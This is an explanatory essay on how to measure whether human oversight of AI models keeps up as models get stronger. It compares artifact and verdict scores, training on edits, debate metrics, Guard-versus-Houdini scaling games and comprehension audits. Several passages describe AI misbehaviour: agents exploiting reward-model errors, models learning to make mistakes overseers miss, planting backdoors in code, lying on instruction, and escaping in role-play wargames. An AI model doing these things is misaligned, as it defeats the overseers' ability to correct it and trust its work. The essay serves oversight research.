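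Their proposal assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging an answer to one is as hard as answering it. Multiple-choice experiments are therefore a poor test of the main reason for training on verdicts.

Leike and colleagues object to imitation because even a perfect imitator can only be as good as its source, and good demonstrations usually require experts. Amplification partly addresses this objection, since the source improves along with the model. Training on rewards has a different weakness, because an agent can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, an agent trained against a fixed reward model, and its predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed.

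Collecting new feedback during training can correct such mistakes if the person notices them. An overseer's verdict score on ordinary outputs may overstate how useful her verdicts are as rewards, because training tends to steer the model toward the outputs she misjudges.

A laboratory can also combine the approaches. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to learn a reward from the assisted person's work instead of imitating it. Meta used verdicts to choose demonstrations for Llama 3. The model wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences selected the best one, and the next version of Llama 3 learned to imitate it.

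### Is the edited version better?

An edit provides both a demonstration and a comparison. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) adds a third signal, the size of the edit, which the model should learn to reduce.

Comparing the edited report with the original can be useful even when the edited report is a poor demonstration. If the officer fixes two of a report's three errors, the edited version is still a flawed example to imitate, but it is better than the original.

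This depends on the edited version being better. In the invented example of 40 reports, the officer's edits changed whether a report was sound in 11 cases. If the laboratory assumes every edited version is better, it will rank 7 of those pairs correctly and 4 incorrectly. If it uses only the reports she flagged before editing, it will rank 6 correctly and 2 incorrectly. Recording her verdict first therefore makes the edits more useful for training.

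The assumption can also fail when an edit improves this document but is a bad example for the model to learn from. A doctor who adds a detail from an unrecorded conversation makes the note more complete, but a model trained on her edit may learn to add details it has no source for.

Penalising a model for the size of the overseer's edit creates a different problem. If an overseer sends a faulty draft unread, the model receives no penalty. A model that learns to minimise edits can do so by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that people don't notice.

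Misra and colleagues assume that users edit in the direction of an ideal model. For a request *x* and two possible responses *y* and *y*′, they require

*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π\*(*y*′ | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*),

where *q* is the probability that the user changes one response into the other, and π\* is the probability that the ideal model writes a given response. If the ideal model is three times as likely to write *y*′ as *y*, the user must be three times as likely to change *y* into *y*′ as the reverse. They also assume that the user has at least some chance of turning any response into the best one. Under these assumptions, editing can never move the overall distribution of responses further from the ideal. An overseer who regularly replaces correct figures with wrong ones would violate them.

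### Learning from small improvements

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gives a theory of how much a system can learn from edits that are only slight improvements. In *coactive learning*, the system repeatedly presents something to a user, such as a list of search results, and the user returns a somewhat better version.

Let *U*(*y*) be the value of an output, *y*ₜ what the system presents in round *t*, *ȳ*ₜ what the user returns, and *y*ₜ\* the best possible output. The theory describes the user's feedback with the condition

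*U*(*ȳ*ₜ) − *U*(*y*ₜ) ≥ α[*U*(*y*ₜ\*) − *U*(*y*ₜ)] − ξₜ.

Here α, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user makes. The *slack* ξₜ measures how far she falls short of that share in round t. Suppose an expert would give the model's report 40 points and the best possible report 100. If the officer's edits raise it to 55, she has made 15 of the 60 possible points of improvement, which satisfies the condition with α = 0.25 and no slack.

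The system scores each output by multiplying its features by a list of weights and adding up the results. It presents the output with the highest score, and after each round it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own. The *regret* is the average gap in value between the best possible outputs and those the system presented. After *T* rounds, it is at most

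(1 / α*T*) Σ ξₜ + 2*R*‖*w*\*‖ / (α√*T*),

where *R* limits the size of the feature lists and ‖*w*\*‖ is the size of the true weights.

The proof limits how much the user can improve the outputs in total. Each improvement she makes moves the system's weights towards the true ones. Because the system always presents its own highest-scoring output, its weights can grow no faster than √*T*, so her total improvement can't either. Her average improvement per round therefore shrinks towards zero. If she always makes at least a fixed share of the possible improvement, the average possible improvement must also shrink towards zero.

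This guarantee requires the value of an output to be a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption for a report. It also requires the slack to become negligible on average. Suppose the model's report is worth 90 points and the officer's edits lower it to 85. With α = 0.25, she should have added 2.5 points but took away 5, so the slack is 7.5. If the slack averages 2 points per report, the first term of the limit stays at 2 / 0.25, or 8 points, however many reports she edits. The system can learn from edits that improve reports only slightly, but if edits regularly make reports worse, it is no longer guaranteed to approach the best output.

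Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether ordinary behaviour provides such improvements. They used records of 16 students searching with Google and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. Based on human assessments of the results, the new list was better for about 60% of searches and worse for about 10%.

### Systems that train on edits

Meta included edited responses in its preference data for Llama 3. Annotators compared two responses and said how strongly they preferred one. For some prompts, they then improved the preferred response by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change. For these prompts, Meta trained the reward model to rank the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. In describing the reward model, Meta doesn't compare it with one trained without the edits, so we can't tell how much they helped.

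In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had several annotators critique each response and say how helpful it was, then had other people edit the response to address the critiques. They left out responses that most critics had called perfect, which had nothing to improve, and those most had called not helpful at all, which would have needed a complete rewrite.

The researchers used 14,461 edited responses to train a model to edit. It returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critiques named clear faults. The researchers suspect the cause was training by imitation, which compares the model's text with the human's piece by piece. People had kept most of the original, so a model that copied everything matched most of the human's text.

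To stop the copying, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged copies. In the bad edits, the annotator had ignored the critiques and followed their own opinion, a common problem early in the project. After training with these rewards, the editing model no longer returned copies. But its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error.

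Comparisons can also lose information when both responses are bad. In the companion dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators say which of two responses is better, or that neither is valid. If even one annotator chooses "neither", the researchers leave the pair out of the reward model's training, so the model learns nothing when an overseer correctly rejects both responses. When Meta trained Llama 3 to use tools such as search engines, annotators instead edited one of the two messages if both had major problems, and the conversation continued from the edited message.

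Misra and colleagues compared training methods on the same edits. They simulated users with a language model that edited summaries and emails to fit hidden preferences, such as "brief" or "bullet points". Thorough users applied every preference and partial users only some of them. The researchers then measured how much a thorough user had to change the trained model's text, relative to its length:

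| Training method | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited version | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As their theory predicts, imitation did worse when users left work unfinished, most clearly on the summaries. Training on preferences did better with these users, but when users were thorough, it made summaries worse than no training did. This may be partly because models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves. Combining the methods worked very well on summaries, but not on emails from users who left work unfinished.

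These results concern matters of style that the simulated users could always recognise. The measure counts only what users change, so it would miss a false claim that nobody corrected.

### Does a better score produce a better model?

The clearest evidence for training on artifacts also comes from Wang and colleagues. They built a system that wrote several drafts, critiqued and edited them, and used a reward model to select the best result. They then trained models to write similar answers in one attempt. The model that had written the drafts improved from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard, while the full system scored at least 91. Training therefore gave the model about half of the full system's advantage.

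No person edited these answers, though, and some of the improvement may have come from selecting the best draft. Training the same model on its unedited drafts would have shown how much the editing added. A weaker model improved much more, from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was also learning from a stronger model's answers.

Meta's experience with code suggests that training artifacts have to be better than what the model already produces. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own code didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the programs, had the model fix those that failed, and kept only the ones that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them.

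The evidence for verdicts is mixed. Zhou and colleagues trained the model that asks users about the website they want, and gave it a lower reward when simulated users answered that they didn't care about a question. That reward is a verdict on the question, not on the requirements document. The document's alignment score, the share of the user's intended requirements that it met, rose from 0.527 to 0.536. The actual gain may be smaller, because the starting model's five section scores average 0.532 rather than 0.527. When the researchers also rewarded the model for the quality of the final document, the score reached 0.559.

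The training covered only two of the document's five sections. Zhou and colleagues report that both kinds of reward also improved the other three. But with the same supporting models as in training, the average for those three fell from 0.500 to 0.487 when the model learned only from users' reactions. It rose to 0.518 with the extra reward, but that reward came from a grader who knew what the user wanted, and a real overseer's laboratory wouldn't have such a grader.

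*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) shows that rewarding models for winning debates can help a judge reach correct verdicts. It measures success by the accuracy of those verdicts, so a laboratory would also need to know whether the trained model gives better answers when there is no opponent.

The judge in a large training run would probably be a model, because people can't provide enough verdicts. A method that makes human judges more accurate may not do the same for a model. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but gave weaker language models no comparable benefit in most settings, and sometimes made them less accurate.

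None of these experiments compared models trained on the work of better and worse human overseers, the comparison that would come closest to what Cotra originally wanted to measure. Most oversight experiments are too small to supply the training data. Each participant in the 2022 sandwiching experiment answered 100 questions with the model's help, whereas Wang and colleagues trained one editing model on more than 14,000 edited responses. A laboratory that already collects edits on that scale could run the comparison by giving a new oversight method to a randomly chosen half of its annotators. It could then train two models per group, one on the group's final artifacts and one on its verdicts, and have experts grade all four models' work on new tasks.

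## Which score shows whether oversight keeps up with stronger models?

Until somebody compares models trained on the work of better and worse overseers, researchers have to judge an oversight method by its artifact score or its verdict score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Stronger models can widen that gap even while people's scores go up, so a rising score alone doesn't show that oversight is keeping up.

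A measure of progress in oversight should rise when the oversight method improves, but not if the only change is that the model makes fewer mistakes or the overseers know more. It should also stay informative as the model becomes more capable than the overseers and its errors become rarer and harder to spot.

### One method, three models

Suppose the council gives its officer a checklist for reviewing reports, and she uses it with three models, each stronger than the last. In this invented example, the stronger models' remaining errors are harder to find and fix, so her hit rate and repair rate fall. Her false-alarm rate stays at 10% and her damage rate at 20%.

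| | First model | Second model | Third model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed reports | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Repair rate | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Verdict score | 82% | 82% | 86.5% |
| Artifact score | 75.6% | 82.4% | 93.3% |
| Gain over unedited reports | +15.6 points | +2.4 points | −1.7 points |

The artifact score rises with every model and the verdict score never falls, although the officer gets worse at both finding and fixing errors. With the third model she misses four flawed reports out of five, and the council would get better reports if she edited nothing. She gets credit in both scores for reports that the model got right.

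Comparing her with somebody who accepts every report removes this credit. On the verdict score, she first leads that person by 22 points, then leads by 2, and then trails by 8.5.

We learn little even from these differences when errors are rare. Suppose a better checklist doubles her hit rate with the third model, from 20% to 40%. Her verdict score rises by 1 point and her artifact score by 0.2. The hit rate shows the improvement much more clearly, but an experimenter needs about 80 flawed reports for each checklist to detect it reliably. At an error rate of 5%, experts would have to grade about 1,600 reports to find 80 flawed ones.

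Both scores would also rise if the council replaced the officer with an engineer. To find out what the checklist contributes, an experimenter has to randomly assign similar people to work with or without it, all using the same model.

### The case for the artifact score

The council acts on the final report, not on the officer's opinion of the draft. The artifact score covers everything she does to improve that report, including steering the model before there is a draft to judge.

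Bowman and colleagues rate success with a fixed model almost as highly as success in full sandwiching. They argue that getting good work out of a model reliably and confidently is already a valuable solution for some purposes. But they limit this claim to the task studied and the model's level of capability, so a high artifact score with today's model is weak evidence about the next model.

A strong model can produce good artifacts whoever oversees it, so subtracting the unedited model's score from the team's score shows how much the overseer added. Dividing that gain by the model's error rate makes the results easier to compare across models. By this measure, the officer reduced the first model's failures by a net 39% and the second's by 12%, but increased the third's by 34%.

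Subtracting the model's solo score from the team's score doesn't help once the overseer can no longer repair the work. The difference is zero for an overseer who spots every error but can't fix any, and also for one who approves everything without reading it.

### The case for the verdict score

A correct verdict is useful even when the overseer could not have repaired the work, because the council can refuse the report or pay an engineer to fix it. Grading verdicts also makes comparisons cleaner, because an experimenter can show the same outputs to people who use different methods.

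One objection to grading verdicts is that judging work can be harder than doing it. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one. An overseer with the same weakness should rewrite the work instead of reviewing it, and her verdict score would understate what she can contribute. Still, an experimenter who recorded only the artifacts wouldn't learn that she was worse at judging.

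A judge can also get a high verdict score by simply believing a model that is usually right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary method named OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On school mathematics problems, such a judge would have been right more than 90% of the time, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer that often.

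Reporting hits and false alarms separately shows that this judge has a hit rate of zero. Neither rate depends directly on how often the model is wrong, so together they track progress across models better than either overall score. The gain in the artifact score is more useful for deciding whether to use a method with a particular model now.

### Comparing honest and dishonest arguments

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth. The experimenter runs each question twice, telling the model to argue for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in the other. The *agent score difference* is

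ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

*p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability she assigns to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. An OpenTrust judge believes both arguments completely, so her difference is zero, however honest the model is when it can choose which answer to argue for.

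The researchers tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing. They avoided infinite values by using a version of the score that, by their formula, equals twice the gap between the two probabilities.

| Method | Agent score difference | Gap between the two probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
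| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

When a judge works alone, she never hears from the model, so it scores points only for agreeing with what she already believes. Debate added 7 to 9 points to that score, so the judge's knowledge of school mathematics could account for most of debate's total. The measure doesn't rise when a model chooses the truth more often, but it does rise with a more expert overseer, unless the experimenter subtracts what she scores without help.

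The researchers compared the score with each model's persuasiveness to see what might happen with stronger models. In debate, the truth's advantage was larger for more persuasive models, while consultancy showed no clear trend. The comparison used five set-ups of three models, which lied only because the researchers told them to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might lie differently.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest extending the measure to other tasks by giving each output a value instead of calling it true or false. The council officer could rate two versions of the water report, one honest and one in which the model followed an instruction to falsify the leakage figure. If she judges well, her ratings will differ a lot, but the final artifacts should differ as little as possible because good editing would remove the false figure.

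They also recommend looking at the worst cases, not only the average. A method that usually rewards honesty could still let through one piece of vulnerable code, and that might be enough for a dangerous model to cause harm.

### Measuring the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They had language models play four games in which a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini*, typically a more capable model, from getting past it. They gave each model a rating in each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the ratings are *E*(G) and *E*(H), the Guard wins with probability

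*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(H) − *E*(G)) / 400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Where the Guards' line is steeper than the Houdinis', overseers gain more from extra ability than the systems they oversee do.

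| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
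| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so Debate's large apparent lead over them is misleading.

These percentages are predictions from the fitted lines, not observed win rates. They also assume that oversight can proceed in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply.

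When the two lines have equal slopes, splitting oversight into smaller steps helps only if the game favours the overseer at equal ability. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, one big step succeeds 9% of the time and two smaller steps 6%. If Guards have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%.

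It also matters why a line is steep. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini won only if its altered program passed the original tests, misbehaved on an input the Houdini had chosen, and avoided the Guard's suspicion. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models, so their advantage came from better programming rather than better deception.

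Recchia and colleagues raise a similar doubt about debate. The questions stayed equally hard, so stronger judges may have done better because they already knew more of the answers rather than because they assessed arguments better. To test this, an experimenter could make the questions harder as the judges improve, or measure how well each judge does without a debate.

The results of Mafia, Debate and Backdoor Code all depend on a verdict, and the result of Wargames depends on whether the Guard prevents an escape. None of the four grades work that the Guard has repaired. An experimenter could have similar overseers edit the work of increasingly capable models and plot the gain in the artifact score in the same way.

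### Grading what people understand

Another option is to test whether the overseer understands the work she has approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this at AI laboratories through *comprehension audits*:

1. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model.
2. The people responsible attend a meeting at short notice, much like the oral defence of a thesis. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.
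3. They have to show a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field understands.
4. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. One critical gap in understanding is enough to fail, and the laboratory then pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap.

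Bodkin and colleagues argue that audits could test progress in scalable oversight by showing whether people who use a technique still understand the important parts of what they are building. Unlike the artifact score, an audit grade doesn't automatically rise with a better model, and it may fall if people stop reading what the model writes. In open-source AI projects, they found that by June 2026 reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

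But understanding is only part of oversight, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes as both understanding a process and exercising control over it. An officer might explain perfectly how a report estimates leakage and still miss a wrong number in it, while another might rightly reject the report because of one figure without understanding anything else in it.

Audits are better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at measuring small improvements. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. No laboratory has piloted the method. People might cram for the meeting, although the short notice makes this harder. The auditors also have to understand the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer, which becomes difficult once the model's knowledge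 exceeds theirs.

### When the model overtakes the experts

Experts have already marked a model's correct answers as wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of them. The researchers initially thought that several of those 49 answers were wrong. After consulting the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was correct.

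Errors in an answer key distort the hit rate most. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of problems and the key is wrong on a different 4%. The model and the key then disagree on 6% of problems, and the experimenter counts all of these as model errors. An overseer with perfect judgement flags only the real errors, so her measured hit rate is 33%. An overseer who shares all the experts' misconceptions could score 100%. The artifact score also rewards an overseer for changing a right answer to match a wrong key.

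Benchmark and grading errors are already common in physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three collections of problems from public sources. They blamed the benchmark or its grading for 148 of them and the model for only four. An overseer who judged all these cases correctly would have seemed, by the benchmark's grades, to miss nearly every error.

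Chandra and colleagues think some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations, which would leave nobody to serve as the expert in a sandwiching experiment. In their experience, people are still needed to choose worthwhile problems. But physicists don't fully agree on what makes a problem interesting, so their opinions are a less reliable reference than a calculation.

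Chandra and colleagues checked every disagreement between the model and the key. This helps, but it misses problems where both gave the same wrong answer, so the corrections can only raise the model's score. An expert who reads the model's solution before deciding which answer is right is also in the same position as the overseer, and may defer to the model. It would be safer to have other experts solve the disputed problems, and a random sample of those where the model and key agreed, without seeing the model's work.

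An experimenter can sometimes do without a better solver by starting from the answer. For example, the one problem that Astra failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Someone who starts with an equation and draws its curve already knows one answer, although other equations may fit too. Similarly, an experimenter who plants an error in a report knows where it is, even if no expert could have found it. But a report without a planted error may still contain one of the model's own mistakes, so planting errors gives a hit rate but not a reliable false-alarm rate.

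### Proofs and tests instead of experts

Computers can check some work that experts can't. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, reduces the need for repeated checking by hand.

Lean can also check software. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI model translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translated program passed its test suite, and the model then proved it correct for every possible input.

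A failed test shows that a program is flawed, provided that the test is right, but a program that passes every test may still fail on another input. A proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that the program is flawed. Tests are therefore best for identifying the flawed programs needed to measure the hit rate, and proofs for identifying the sound programs needed to measure the false-alarm rate.

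| Reference | What it supplies for the artifact score | What it supplies for the verdict score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker, when the work is itself a formal proof | Whether the final proof is valid | Hits and false alarms |
| Proof that a program meets its specification | Final programs that are certainly sound | False alarms |
| Test suite | Share of tests the final program passes | Hits on flaws that the tests reveal |
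| Planted error | Whether the final version still contains it | Hits on that error |
| Numerical answer key | Whether the final answer is right | Hits and false alarms on the answer, but not the reasoning |

The last row applies to TheoPhysEval, which graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that a working program or a matching number doesn't by itself show that the theoretical argument is valid. When only final answers are graded, an overseer who rejects a bad derivation that happens to reach the right answer would lose a point.

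Automatic graders also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their final runs that two of their questions left conventions unspecified, so they had to allow more than one choice of convention. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, most of the errors in two of the three public-source collections came from rule-based grading programs.

A proof checker avoids many of these problems, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user intended. If the specification for a login system doesn't limit password attempts, a program can meet it and still be insecure. People have to judge the specification, and the experimenter needs another reference to grade their judgement. Most of the council's report can't be formally proved either. A computer can check that the costs add up, but it can't prove facts such as the age of the pipes.

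Where a checker works, the council could use it instead of the officer. Experiments on such tasks are therefore mainly useful for learning about tasks with no checker, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a method may do well only where the right answer is available. An experimenter could test this by trying the same method on programs with known flaws and on written reports with planted errors, then comparing the share it catches in each.
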